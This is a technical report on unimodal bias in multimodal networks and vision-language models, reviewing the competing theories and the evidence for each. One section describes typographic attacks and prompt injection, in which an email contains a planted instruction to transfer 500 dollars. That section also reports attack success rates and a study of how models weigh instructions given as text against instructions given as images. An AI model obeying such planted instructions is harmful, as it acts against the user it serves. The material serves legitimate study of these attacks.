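# Why multimodal models over-rely on one modality, and what training can fix it

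## What multimodal models are and what it means to over-rely on one input

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, such as video frames and their soundtrack, or a photograph and a question about it. Each kind of input is called a modality, which *Multimodal Machine Learning* (Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency, 2017) defines as "the way in which something happens or is experienced". Engineers build such models because the inputs often complement each other. In a video, for example, the soundtrack can reveal a door slamming off camera, while the frames can show a silent wave of the hand. A network with two inputs should do at least as well as a network with one.

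A network given more inputs often does worse. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) tested networks on Kinetics, a standard set of video clips covering 400 human actions. Accuracy was 72.6% with video frames alone, 71.4% with frames and sound, and 70.0% with frames, sound and optical flow (a map of how pixels move between frames).

This is strange because the bigger network contains the smaller one. If the weights that carry sound into the final layer were zero, the bigger network would be the video-only network, which scores 72.6%. Training could find that solution, but it doesn't. Much newer systems have a similar problem. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests ten models that take text, video and audio. In most of them, adding audio lowered accuracy on average across the possible combinations of inputs. Text contributed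 the most in all ten.

### Encoders, fusion and joint training

In most multimodal classifiers, each modality has its own encoder, the part of the network that turns raw input into features. Features are lists of numbers that later layers use. A fusion step combines the features, and a classifier turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

Multimodal models can fuse their inputs at different depths. Early fusion combines the inputs before any separate encoder has processed them, intermediate fusion joins the streams partway through the network, and late fusion joins them just before the output. *Review of multimodal machine learning approaches in healthcare* (2024) warns that with early fusion, a data-rich modality such as vision can take a disproportionate share of the network's attention. Researchers define late fusion differently. Wang and colleagues concatenate the final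 features from each encoder, feed them to a small classifier, and call this late fusion. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDMP*, call the same operation intermediate fusion and use "late fusion" only for adding up the class scores from each modality. This report uses "late fusion" for both.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. At $p = 0.9$ the loss is about 0.1, and at $p = 0.1$ it is 2.3. Gradient descent computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. Joint training updates all the encoders and the fusion layers together, using one loss. That loss depends only on the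 combined answer, so it does not reward the network for getting part of the answer from each input.

A network can also lower its training loss by learning patterns that hold only in the training examples. This is overfitting, and researchers measure it as the gap between the loss on the training set and the loss on held-out examples. On Kinetics, the joint sound-and-video network had lower training error than the video-only network but higher error on held-out clips, so it was overfitting rather than failing to learn.

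Researchers use a linear probe to test each encoder separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show which one joint training has weakened. They freeze one encoder, discard the rest of the network, and train a single linear layer on the encoder's features. Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*. On VGG-Sound, a set of video clips with sound, the encoder for video frames scored 15.6% after joint training, against 23.2% when the same kind of encoder was trained alone. The audio encoder's score barely changed (43.4% against 45.2%). On UCF101, a set of action clips, the optical-flow encoder scored 7.7% after joint training with one fusion method, against 75.0% when trained alone.

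However, a probe only measures what an encoder's features contain, so it can't detect when a network has good features but makes little use of them. This limitation matters more for the next kind of model.

### How a vision-language model is put together

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It usually combines an image encoder, a connector, and a large language model already trained on a great deal of text. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such model processes an image. The system first resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels. The encoder cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a feature vector for each. The connector, a small two-layer network, merges the vectors from each two-by-two block of patches into one image token, a vector of the same length as those the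 language model uses for pieces of words. An image of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches and so 256 image tokens.

The image tokens then sit in the language model's context alongside the text. The Qwen 2.5 VL models, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes them, treat a patch vector there "like the embedding of any other token". From that mixed sequence the model predicts its answer one text token at a time:

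$$P(y \mid v, x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid v, x, y_{<i})$$

Here $v$ is the image tokens, $x$ is the prompt text and $y$ is the answer. Training computes the loss only on text tokens, so the model never has to predict any part of the image. The image is useful during this training only to the extent that it makes the next word easier to predict. This design is a rather lopsided form of intermediate fusion, because the language model both combines the inputs and does all the text processing.

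Shapourian and colleagues give the common training recipe as four stages:

1. Pretraining of the image encoder, which most developers skip by taking an existing one.
2. Alignment, in which the encoder and the language model usually stay frozen and only the connector learns, typically from images with captions.
3. Instruction tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to requests about images.
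4. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check.

The amount of data varies widely between training stages. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports 67 billion tokens for alignment, then roughly two trillion to train every part of the model, including plain text to preserve its language skills. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning follow. In *LoopVL* (2026), instruction tuning uses 16.81 billion tokens and reinforcement learning uses 6 million, nearly three thousand times fewer.

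Some teams change the order. The models in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) have no separate alignment stage, so a randomly initialised connector is trained together with the language model from the first step of instruction tuning. Other teams include images in the language model's pretraining, which Shapourian and colleagues say needs far more image-text data and can make the early phase unstable.

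A VLM differs from the Kinetics network in the order of its training. The Kinetics network's sound and video encoders learned the task together, but the language model in the usual VLM finishes its text training before training on images begins. An explanation based on encoders that start training together and compete may therefore not apply to the usual VLM.

### When leaning on one input is right

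Unequal use of the inputs is not a fault in itself. Information theory gives a clean way to say when it becomes one. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) divides what two inputs reveal about an answer into redundancy ($R$, what both contain), uniqueness ($U_1$ and $U_2$, what only one contains) and synergy ($S$, what emerges only from the two together). The equations in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) then imply, for the second input,

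$$R + U_2 = I(X_2; Y), \qquad U_2 + S = I(X_2; Y \mid X_1).$$

The left-hand equation is how much the second input reveals about the answer $Y$ by itself. The right-hand one is how much it adds once the first input is known, which is also the price of ignoring it. An input can be highly informative and still cost nothing to ignore, if everything in it is redundant. (The redundancy becomes valuable again on the day the other input is noisy or missing.)

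Researchers can't measure these quantities directly in a real video, so they compare accuracies. Wei, Luo and colleagues give an example of each case. On AVE, a set of clips showing 28 kinds of event, accuracy is 62.2% with sound alone, 31.4% with video alone, and 66.2% with joint training. Relying more on sound is therefore justified here, and three methods that try to even out the two contributions lowered accuracy to between 63.6% and 65.6%. Other balancing methods raised it, one of them to 70.9%, so the jointly trained network had not necessarily learned everything useful from the video, even though its reliance on sound was justified.

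By contrast, on CREMA-D, a set of clips labelled with emotions, video alone gives 62.2% and sound alone 57.3%. The joint network reaches only 58.8%, and its audio branch performs better than its visual one. The network over-relies on sound because it fails to use useful visual information.

Over-reliance on audio may not fully explain even this example. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, Wei, Luo and Luo (2025) increased the training signal to the audio branch fivefold on CREMA-D, and accuracy rose. It should have fallen if too much audio were the whole problem. Some of the shortfall may be due to undertraining. In the 2026 experiments, multiplying the learning rate (the size of each training step) by fifteen raised the joint network's accuracy from 58.8% to 63.5% without any rebalancing.

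The 2025 paper also proposes that each modality should count in inverse proportion to the variance of the predictions made from it. People do something close to this. When sight conflicts with touch or hearing, they weight each sense by its reliability, often nearly as well as an ideal statistician would. Justified reliance therefore changes with the conditions. If a model's preference for one modality stays the same when that input is degraded, as when a picture is blurred or a text is garbled, there is reason to suspect over-reliance.

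Measures of reliance also need careful interpretation. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise hand gestures from colour images and depth maps, then cut the flow of information between its two branches. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth, while the depth branch lost 1% without colour. The network therefore relied almost entirely on depth, but the results would be the same if colour had nothing to add. Their rebalancing method improved accuracy on new examples, which is better evidence of a fault.

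### Three behaviours that look alike

VLMs do several things that an observer might put down to too much trust in text. Three of them need separate treatment.

When a text passage contradicts an image, a model may follow the text. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a clear blue sky, a passage that describes the sky as overcast and grey, and a question about the sky's colour. An input like this is called a modality conflict. Neither answer counts as correct, so the test measures which source the model follows.

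A model may rely on the words in an image rather than the object shown. For example, if a model is given a photo of an apple with a paper label reading "pear" and answers "pear", the label has worked as a typographic attack.

A model may also obey an instruction planted in material it was only meant to read, which is called prompt injection. In an example from *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a line ordering a transfer of 500 dollars. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instruction. Rates from different papers are hard to compare because papers score success differently. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) counts visible responses that carry out the injected operation, such as appending a marker, while Zhang and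 colleagues, in one of their two benchmarks, count any working call to the function the attacker wanted.

There are good reasons to doubt that all of this has a single cause. In the sky example, the image and the passage conflict, and the model can follow the passage either because it is the stronger evidence or because the model gives text more weight than its strength warrants, which is integration bias. Barua and colleagues separate the two and find that a model can follow the text even while it weights the image more heavily, so following the passage doesn't prove that a model over-relies on text.

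In the apple example, the label and the fruit come in through the same encoder, so this is not a case of one modality overriding another. A more plausible cause is training on reading text. Qwen3-VL's training data include some 60 million examples of text in images, about half of them synthetic. Because the label is part of the image, a remedy that makes a model attend more to its images might not reduce the label's influence, and might even increase it.

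A planted instruction is not evidence about anything, and language models with no image input obey such instructions too, so an imbalance between modalities cannot be the root cause of this behavior. But whether a model follows an instruction still depends partly on the modality it arrives in. Zhang and colleagues gave six VLMs 21 pairs of harmless, incompatible instructions (such as reply in French and reply in German), one as text and the other as an image of text. Every model followed either kind almost perfectly when it came alone. When the two clashed, the models followed the text version between 2 and 300 times as often. The models can therefore read instructions in images but favor those given as text. Zhang and colleagues trace this preference to instruction tuning, since the gap is largely absent in models that have not been through that stage. Here, neglecting images helps protect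 models against instructions planted in them, and a training method that puts images and text on an equal footing could remove that protection.

### Rival names for the problem

Over-reliance in jointly trained networks has several names. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) described "unimodal biases" in models that answer questions about images. If nearly every banana in the training set is yellow, a model can learn to answer "yellow" without using the picture, and then get a green banana wrong. Wu and colleagues call the process greedy learning, Du and colleagues call it modality laziness, and Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) named it in the title of their paper, *Modality Competition*. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) lists these as names for one phenomenon, but then uses "unimodal bias" more narrowly, to mean that a network learns its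 modalities at different times.

Most terms for this problem imply a particular cause. Here, unimodal bias is the general term for a jointly trained network's tendency to rely on one modality and underuse the others, whatever the reason. Greedy learning is the hypothesis that the network settles on whichever modality is fastest to learn from. Modality competition is the hypothesis that the network learns only the modality that better matches its random starting weights. Modality laziness is the hypothesis that training stops improving the encoders once easy features have fitted the training data. Wu and colleagues, who proposed the greedy learning hypothesis, studied intermediate fusion, while the groups behind the other two studied late fusion, so some of the disagreement may come from the networks they chose.

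## Why joint training lets one modality win

Joint training rewards only the combined answer, so a network can neglect one of its inputs without penalty. That doesn't explain why neglect is so common or which input will be neglected. Researchers have proposed five main explanations, mostly for networks whose encoders learn together from scratch, but haven't settled on one. In October 2026, *MOSAIC* (2026), a paper on networks that do several tasks at once, still listed both greedy learning and competition between modalities as causes.

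### Learning speed and the saddle point

The most exact account comes from networks simple enough to analyse on paper. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, by Yedi Zhang, Peter Latham and Andrew Saxe, studies networks in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but because its weight matrices are multiplied together, it still learns unevenly, and the loss stays flat for long stretches and then drops suddenly.

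With two layers and late fusion, the network takes inputs $x_A$ and $x_B$ and computes

$$\hat y = W_A^2 W_A^1 x_A + W_B^2 W_B^1 x_B,$$

where the superscripts number the layers. The loss is the mean squared error, and the weights start out small and random. Gradient descent then changes the two layers of branch B at the rates

$$\tau \frac{dW_B^1}{dt} = (W_B^2)^\top e_B, \qquad \tau \frac{dW_B^2}{dt} = e_B\,(W_B^1)^\top.$$

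Here $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate, and $e_B$ measures how strongly $x_B$ is still related to the network's errors. Each layer changes at a rate proportional to the other layer's weights. If the weights in both layers are zero, neither layer changes, however much $x_B$ could reduce the error.

This creates a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but moving the weights in the right direction would still lower the loss. At one saddle, branch A fits the output as well as it can alone and branch B is at zero. At another, the roles are swapped. Training from small random weights doesn't land exactly on a saddle, but it passes close to one, where the slope is almost zero, and slows down sharply. The loss curve flattens, and while it stays flat, the network uses only one modality.

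Early fusion has no such saddle, so the network goes from zero to the full solution in one transition. Both inputs pass through the same second layer, so once that layer has grown large enough to use $x_A$, the first-layer weights for $x_B$ can grow quickly too.

How long does the one-modality phase last? Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the times at which the network learns each input, with A first. Let $\Sigma_{yx_A}$ be the covariance between the output and $x_A$, $\Sigma_A$ the covariance of $x_A$ with itself, and $\Sigma_{AB}$ the covariance between the two inputs. For small starting weights,

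$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{\lVert \Sigma_{yx_A} \rVert - \lVert \Sigma_{yx_B} \rVert}{\lVert \Sigma_{yx_B} - \Sigma_{yx_A}\Sigma_A^{-1}\Sigma_{AB} \rVert}.$$

In the first stage of the derivation, while the weights are near zero, each branch grows exponentially at a rate set by its input's covariance with the output. Branch A, whose input has the larger covariance, is therefore learned first, at time $t_A$, while branch B grows more slowly. In the second stage, after $t_A$, B can grow only on what A has left unexplained, which is the quantity in the denominator. When the inputs are uncorrelated, A explains none of B's covariance with the output, and the ratio reduces to $\lVert \Sigma_{yx_A} \rVert / \lVert \Sigma_{yx_B} \rVert$.

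Suppose the inputs are single numbers and $y = x_A + 3x_B$, where $x_A$ has variance 4, $x_B$ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The covariance of each input with the output is its true weight times its variance, which gives 4 for A and 3 for B, so the network learns A first and B takes a third longer. But an input's contribution to the output variance is its weight squared times its variance, which is 4 for A and 9 for B. During the plateau, the network has therefore explained only 4 of the 13 units of output variance, whereas learning B first would have explained 9. Zhang, Latham and Saxe call this superficial modality preference. In a toy task from *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), the network also first learns the sensor that reduces the loss less.

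In this model, a routine choice about how to scale the inputs can even decide which modality the network learns first. Recording $x_A$ in units twice as large halves its values, which lowers its variance to 1 and raises its true weight to 2. Its contribution is still 4, but its covariance with the output falls to 2, so the network learns B first.

Correlation between the inputs lengthens the delay. In the original example, a correlation of 0.5 between $x_A$ and $x_B$ raises the time ratio from 1.3 to 2.3, and a correlation of 0.9 raises it to about 9. During the delay, the weight on $x_A$ also captures part of B's effect. At a correlation of 0.5, it climbs to 1.75 before falling back to its true value of 1. If the two inputs carry exactly the same information, the denominator is zero and the network never learns B, but nothing is lost because B is redundant. At a correlation of 0.9, B still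 has information that A lacks, and the network learns it very late.

The delay between learning A and learning B also depends on where the network fuses the modalities. In a late-fusion linear network, adding layers slows both branches by the same factor, so the ratio of their learning times doesn't change. With intermediate fusion, the modalities share the layers after the fusion point. Learning A increases the weights in those layers, which speeds up learning B, so earlier fusion shortens the delay.

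Zhang, Latham and Saxe checked this in nonlinear networks that identify a digit from two handwritten images, each treated as a modality. Noise corrupted the second image in 60% of examples, the first in 20%, and neither in the rest. In five-layer fully connected networks with fusion at the first layer, the slower modality took 1.3 times as long as the faster one to reach 50% accuracy. This ratio rose steadily as fusion moved later, reaching 6.4 with fusion at the last layer. In convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the ratio stayed near 1.1 with fusion up to the third layer and reached 2.5 with fusion at the last.

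The linear network always learns the second modality eventually, unless that modality is redundant, and with plenty of data the delay does no harm. Overfitting makes the bias permanent. In one experiment, a late-fusion network received two inputs of 50 numbers each. With 700 training examples, it performed better than any network using one input. With 70, it learned A and then, during the plateau, began to fit chance patterns in the training set through A, so its error on new examples rose while its training loss stayed flat.

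Engineers usually keep the version of a network that does best on held-out data. Here that version comes just after the network learns A, and it makes almost no use of B. If they keep training until the network has learned B, it has already overfitted A and can end up worse than a network trained on A alone. Wang and colleagues base gradient blending on a similar observation, that modalities overfit at different rates. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) concludes from this kind of theory that adjusting the gradients can't fully correct the bias left by a phase of learning mostly from one modality.

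Early fusion removes the neglect of one modality in the linear case, but it can cause that neglect when the task is nonlinear. Zhang, Latham and Saxe trained two-layer networks on $y = x_A + \mathrm{XOR}(x_B)$, where $x_B$ is a pair of signs and XOR depends on whether they match. Late-fusion networks always learned the task. Early-fusion networks had difficulty learning it, and when $x_A$ had a large variance they could get stuck using $x_A$ alone. The separate branches in late fusion let the network develop features specific to $x_B$, the harder input.

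It is also uncertain how far the theory applies to practical networks. The time ratio holds in two-layer networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) when the target is linear, and it also holds for a classification loss. But nobody has proved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists this as an open problem.

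### Greedy learning

Two years earlier, and without the mathematics, Wu and colleagues had put speed at the centre of their greedy learner hypothesis.

Their networks have a separate branch for each modality, with fusion modules that pass information between the branches at several depths. Each branch makes its own prediction and has its own loss, and training minimises the sum of these losses rather than a single joint loss. This pushes each branch to predict accurately, but it doesn't ensure that the branch learns from its own input. A branch can also lower its loss by using information that the fusion modules bring from the other branch, which is quicker if the other modality is easier to learn.

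To measure the result, Wu and colleagues defined the conditional utilization rate. For a network that takes colour video and depth maps, the rate for depth given colour is

$$u(\text{depth} \mid \text{colour}) = \frac{A(f_{\text{colour}}) - A(f'_{\text{colour}})}{A(f_{\text{colour}})},$$

where $A(f_{\text{colour}})$ is the accuracy of the colour branch in the intact network and $A(f'_{\text{colour}})$ is its accuracy with the flow from depth cut off. They made the cut by replacing the depth features at each fusion module with their average over the training set. The colour branch then still received numbers of a normal size, but they held no information about the clip in question. For the hand-gesture network, the rate for depth given colour was 0.63 and the rate for colour given depth was 0.01.

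A single lopsided network could be an accident, so the researchers trained dozens per task with different learning rates and random starting weights. In a control where both branches received the same input, the difference between the two rates was spread evenly around zero, so neither branch had a built-in advantage. With different inputs, the average difference was about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for coloured digits and 0.1 for front and back views of 3D objects. The data therefore bias the outcome in a consistent direction, though individual networks vary widely around the average.

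The coloured digits show how harmful this can be. Each example pairs a grey image of a digit with a coloured one. Colour nearly determines the digit in the training set but hardly helps to predict it in the test data. A network trained on the grey images alone reached 99% accuracy. A network trained on both in the ordinary way reached 45%, not far above the 41% from the coloured images alone.

The evidence that speed is the cause is weaker. Wu and colleagues measured speed by adding up the size of the updates to the weights that carry each modality, relative to the size of those weights. Differences in speed closely tracked differences in use. But both measurements come from the same jointly trained network, and a network that relies on depth will make large updates to the weights that carry depth. Their intervention is more convincing evidence. When they sped up learning from the neglected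 modality, the network used its inputs more evenly and, on average, did better on new data. They also found that a stronger penalty on large weights, a standard treatment for overfitting, made the imbalance worse.

The hypothesis doesn't explain why networks learn some modalities faster than others. In linear networks, the saddle-point analysis shows that the speed depends on the input's covariance with the output. It also suggests why the slower modality might never catch up. Wu and colleagues trained each network until it fitted the training set perfectly, then kept the version with the best validation accuracy. The same procedure turns a delay into a permanent bias in the linear network with 70 examples.

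### Modality competition

If the two inputs are equally easy to learn from, learning speed can't determine which one the model relies on. Huang and colleagues proved that in some networks the outcome can depend on chance, and that the model sometimes ends up relying on the weaker input.

In their model there are $K$ classes and two modalities, and each modality has one characteristic pattern per class. An example from modality $r$ is

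$$X^r = M^r z^r + \xi^r,$$

where the columns of $M^r$ are the patterns, $z^r$ lists how strongly each pattern is present, and $\xi^r$ is noise. Most entries of $z^r$ are zero, which is why this is called a sparse model. Usually the pattern for the correct class is the strongest. In a small share of examples, $\mu_r$, it is fainter than the others, and that modality alone can't identify the class. A recording of a barking dog might be mostly traffic noise, for instance, while the picture is clear.

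Each encoder is a single layer of neurons, and the classifier just adds up the outputs of the neurons assigned to each class. A neuron gives no output for negative inputs and behaves like an ordinary ReLU for large ones. For small positive inputs, its output grows as the input to the power $q$, with $q$ at least 3. The proof depends on that curve. Let $\Gamma$ be the best match between any neuron in an encoder and the pattern it needs to find. Early in training,

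$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\, \Gamma_t^{\,q-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is roughly constant.

With $q = 3$, the growth rate depends on the square of the match, so a small relative lead grows. Suppose two modalities have the same $A$, but one starts with a match of 0.011 and the other with 0.010. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has only reached about 0.1. In the two-layer linear network, each branch grows in proportion to its current size, so a 10% lead would stay a 10% lead. This accounts for much of the difference between the two theories, since random starting weights can decide the outcome when $q = 3$ but hardly matter in the linear network.

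That race is the first of two phases. In the second, the leading modality's neurons enter the range where they behave like ordinary ReLUs, and the loss begins to fall quickly. Huang and colleagues proved that the other modality's match stays near its starting value until the loss has almost converged.

The theorems compare this with separate training. A network trained on modality $r$ alone reaches zero training error, and its test error is about $\mu_r$, so it fails only where its input is inadequate. The joint network also reaches zero training error, but its test error is about

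$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2,$$

where $p_r$ is the probability that modality $r$ wins, and the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. Say the first modality is inadequate in 1% of examples and the second in 5%, and the first wins with probability 0.8. The joint network then has an error rate of 1.8%, worse than the 1% from the first modality alone. A network that had learned both would fail mainly when both were inadequate, perhaps 0.05% of the time if those failures are independent. A stronger signal improves a modality's odds, but the weaker one always keeps some chance of winning.

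Modalities compete separately for each class, so a network could learn dogs from pictures and sirens from sound. The theorem doesn't show that the network ignores a whole modality, as the name "modality competition" might suggest. It guarantees that a losing encoder, tested alone, has an error rate of at least $1/K$ for $K$ classes. The paper describes this as almost random guessing, but with 100 classes the bound is only 1%, while guessing would give an error rate of 99%.

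The experiments suggest larger losses. Huang and colleagues trained networks to classify products from images and text, then tested the joint network's image encoder alone. Its accuracy was zero on some classes, including "fabric" and "business", where a network trained only on images had classified some examples correctly.

A one-layer encoder also can't do most of what practical encoders do. It has to match whole patterns directly and can't build complicated features from simple ones. The proof also assumes that the patterns within each modality don't overlap. The classifier's weights are all fixed at 1, so it can't learn to give a weak modality more weight or a noisy one less. Huang and colleagues say the theory adapts easily to a trained classifier. Adding more layers would be harder, and the analysis covers only late fusion.

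The analysis also assumes that training starts from random weights, which is often false now that many systems use pretrained encoders. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) extends the same data model to encoders that train separately before fusion. In that setting, the right amount of separate training can determine which modality wins before joint training begins, rather than leaving it to chance.

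### Modality laziness

Du and colleagues attribute the neglect to the end of training. Once the network has fitted the training data with easy features, further training does little to teach it others, even ones that would help on new examples.

They formalise this by treating features as votes. Each feature is right about some share of examples, wrong about a smaller share, and absent from the rest, and the network's prediction is the majority vote. Training adds features in order of how often they are right and stops when there are no training errors left. Suppose a video network needs six features to fit the training set and a sound network needs five. Trained separately, they learn eleven features in total, but the theorem implies that a joint network learns at most five. Both of its encoders can therefore be worse than the separately trained ones, as Du and colleagues had found with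 linear probes.

The theorem is about counting features and says nothing about gradients, but the gradient gives the same picture. Take a two-class problem in which the branches contribute scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ in favour of the correct class, and let $p$ be the probability the network gives to that class. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weights $\theta_B$ of encoder B is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_B} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s_B}{\partial \theta_B}.$$

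The factor $1-p$ depends on both branches together. If branch A alone raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, that factor drops from 0.5 to 0.01, and encoder B receives a signal fifty times weaker on that example, even if B has learned nothing yet.

Two papers build their theories on this shared factor. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) shows that when the branches meet only in a final linear layer, only the shared error links their updates, and the better branch dominates that error. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) analyses a case where text is less noisy than images. The text branch quickly removes most of the error, and the image encoder's gradient shrinks towards zero while its features are still poor.

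Attention-based fusion, in which the network computes how much weight to give each modality, adds another imbalance. *RollingQ* (2025) tracked the gradients of the audio and visual encoders on CREMA-D and Kinetic-Sound, a dataset of clips with sound. When attention began to concentrate on audio, the audio encoder's gradient rose well above the visual encoder's. Both gradients shrank as the loss fell, but the visual gradient never overtook the audio one, so the visual encoder did not catch up after the audio encoder had converged.

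Du and colleagues also ruled out the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, as a simpler explanation. They tried six optimisers for joint training on VGG-Sound, and the video encoder's probe accuracy ranged from 13.6% to 19.7%, below the 23.2% from separate training.

A more revealing test used UCF101, a set of action clips with video frames and optical flow. Researchers trained the two encoders separately, froze them, and then trained only a linear classifier on the combined features. When they split that classifier into its two halves, the half for frames scored 68.2%, compared with 77.1% for the separately trained frame network. The half for optical flow scored 52.9%, compared with 75.0%. Training the classifier on both modalities together therefore failed to make full use of features the encoders had already learned. Competition between randomly initialised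 encoders can't explain this, because the encoders were trained and frozen beforehand.

However, joint training can learn features that exist only in the relation between the inputs. Du and colleagues call these paired features. In one artificial dataset, the label depends on whether two hidden vectors, one behind each input, point in similar directions. Networks with one input scored about 51%, no better than guessing, while the joint network scored 92%. Real data also contain paired features. In ten selected classes of Kinetics, sound alone gave 1% accuracy, video alone gave 46.1%, and averaging their predictions gave 46.3%, while joint training reached 54.7%. By the theorem, separate training does better only when paired features help less than the single-modality features that joint training doesn't learn.

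The main weakness of Du and colleagues' theory is its assumption that learning stops once the network makes no more training errors. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training slows at that point but doesn't halt. A network with too much data to fit never reaches that point, so the theory would predict much less laziness there. Du and colleagues also assume the order in which features are learned, citing other work on networks' preference for easy features. In the linear theory, by contrast, the more useful input can be learned second.

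### Noise in the shared layers

These theories mostly concern the branches, while *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examines the layers that combine them. A neuron in those layers can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. If it carries a useful feature from modality A and noise from modality B, the network can't suppress the noise without losing the useful feature. B's contribution then arrives mixed with noise, does little to reduce the loss, and disappears.

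They give a lower bound on how often features from different modalities share a neuron. For $m$ modalities it is

$$m(m-1)\,\frac{(\dim f_{\min})^2}{\left(\sum_i \dim f_i\right)^2},$$

where $\dim f_i$ is the number of features from encoder $i$ and $f_{\min}$ is the smallest encoder. They describe this as quadratic growth in the number of modalities. But if all the encoders are the same size, the bound simplifies to $1 - 1/m$, which is a half for two modalities, three quarters for four, and then levels off.

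Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that networks end up sharing neurons in this way because gradient descent favours low-rank solutions, which use few independent directions. The layer then has too few directions to keep noise and useful features apart. The proof assumes that every feature holds the same amount of unique information about the answer, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The definition of interfering features has a more basic problem. It requires the information that two features carry about the answer to sum to zero, and also requires at least one of them to be informative. The two conditions can't both hold, because information can't be negative.

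The experiments are better support than the theorems. On MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records, the team compared two copies of the encoder for the neglected modality. One learned only through the fusion layers, and the other also had its own loss. The gap between them widened as the number of modalities grew. When the team forced the network to give the neglected modality more weight, the rank of the combined representation collapsed at a weight of around 4, falling below that of a network trained on the neglected modality alone. When they trained the encoders in a way meant to free up directions, the rank fell much less and predictions improved. One existing system's score for predicting whether patients would return to hospital rose from 0.735 to 0.760, on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better encoders could produce some of that gain under any of the theories,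 so the behaviour of the rank is more specific evidence.

Damage in the shared layers can also harm the dominant modality. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) tested cross-attention, a kind of fusion in which each modality's features are adjusted using the other's, in seven settings. In all seven, the dominant modality's own pathway was less accurate than when trained alone, by an average of 11.6 percentage points, so "dominant" only means doing better than the other modality in the same network. For language models that take non-text inputs, *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) places the failure even later, in the language model itself, which hasn't learned to use the information the encoders represent.

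### Where the accounts agree and conflict

All of these explanations depend on the parts of the network that the modalities share, and none requires the neglected input to be uninformative. They differ on what puts one modality ahead and what keeps the other behind.

| Account | What puts one modality ahead | What keeps the other behind | Where it was worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Larger covariance with the output | A saddle point, then overfitting | Linear networks, any fusion depth |
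| Greedy learning | Faster learning, cause unspecified | A shortcut through the fusion modules | Experiments with intermediate fusion |
| Modality competition | Starting weights and signal strength, class by class | A small lead that compounds | One-layer encoders, late fusion |
| Modality laziness | Features that are right most often | Training errors run out | Late fusion, features as votes |
| Representation collapse | Less noise in the shared neurons | Too few independent directions | Learned fusion layers in general |

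Experiments can settle some of the disagreements. The same modality would win every repeated training run if the data alone decided the winner, and wins would split evenly if chance alone did. In the runs by Wu and colleagues, wins split evenly when the inputs were identical and unevenly when they differed. Both the data and the starting weights therefore seem to matter, which is consistent with the competition theorem, although the theorem doesn't cover the kind of fusion those networks used.

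The two accounts also predict different effects from longer training. In the linear theory, the network only learns the second modality later, so if it isn't overfitting, it should eventually learn both. On the laziness account, extra training should do little once the training errors are gone. Wei, Luo and colleagues found that a much higher learning rate improved the joint network on CREMA-D without any rebalancing. This fits the linear theory's prediction, although a higher learning rate changes other things too. Both accounts could be right about different networks, depending on how much data there is for the network's size.

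The frozen-encoder test on UCF101 is the hardest result to explain if the imbalance comes only from the encoders. Both encoders had learned good features through separate training, but a single jointly trained layer brought the imbalance back. Pretraining the encoders may therefore remove one cause of the imbalance and leave another in place.

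## Gradient blending: weighting each modality by how well it generalises

Wang and colleagues presented gradient blending in June 2020, before most of these explanations appeared, as a cure for overfitting, which they had identified as the reason their larger networks did worse on Kinetics. Adding sound and optical flow to video frames had cut accuracy on new clips from 72.6% to 70.0%. Accuracy on the training clips rose from 90.0% with frames alone to 95.6% with sound added and 96.5% with all three inputs. Sound overfitted most, and a network trained on it alone identified 85.9% of the training clips correctly but only 19.7% of the new ones.

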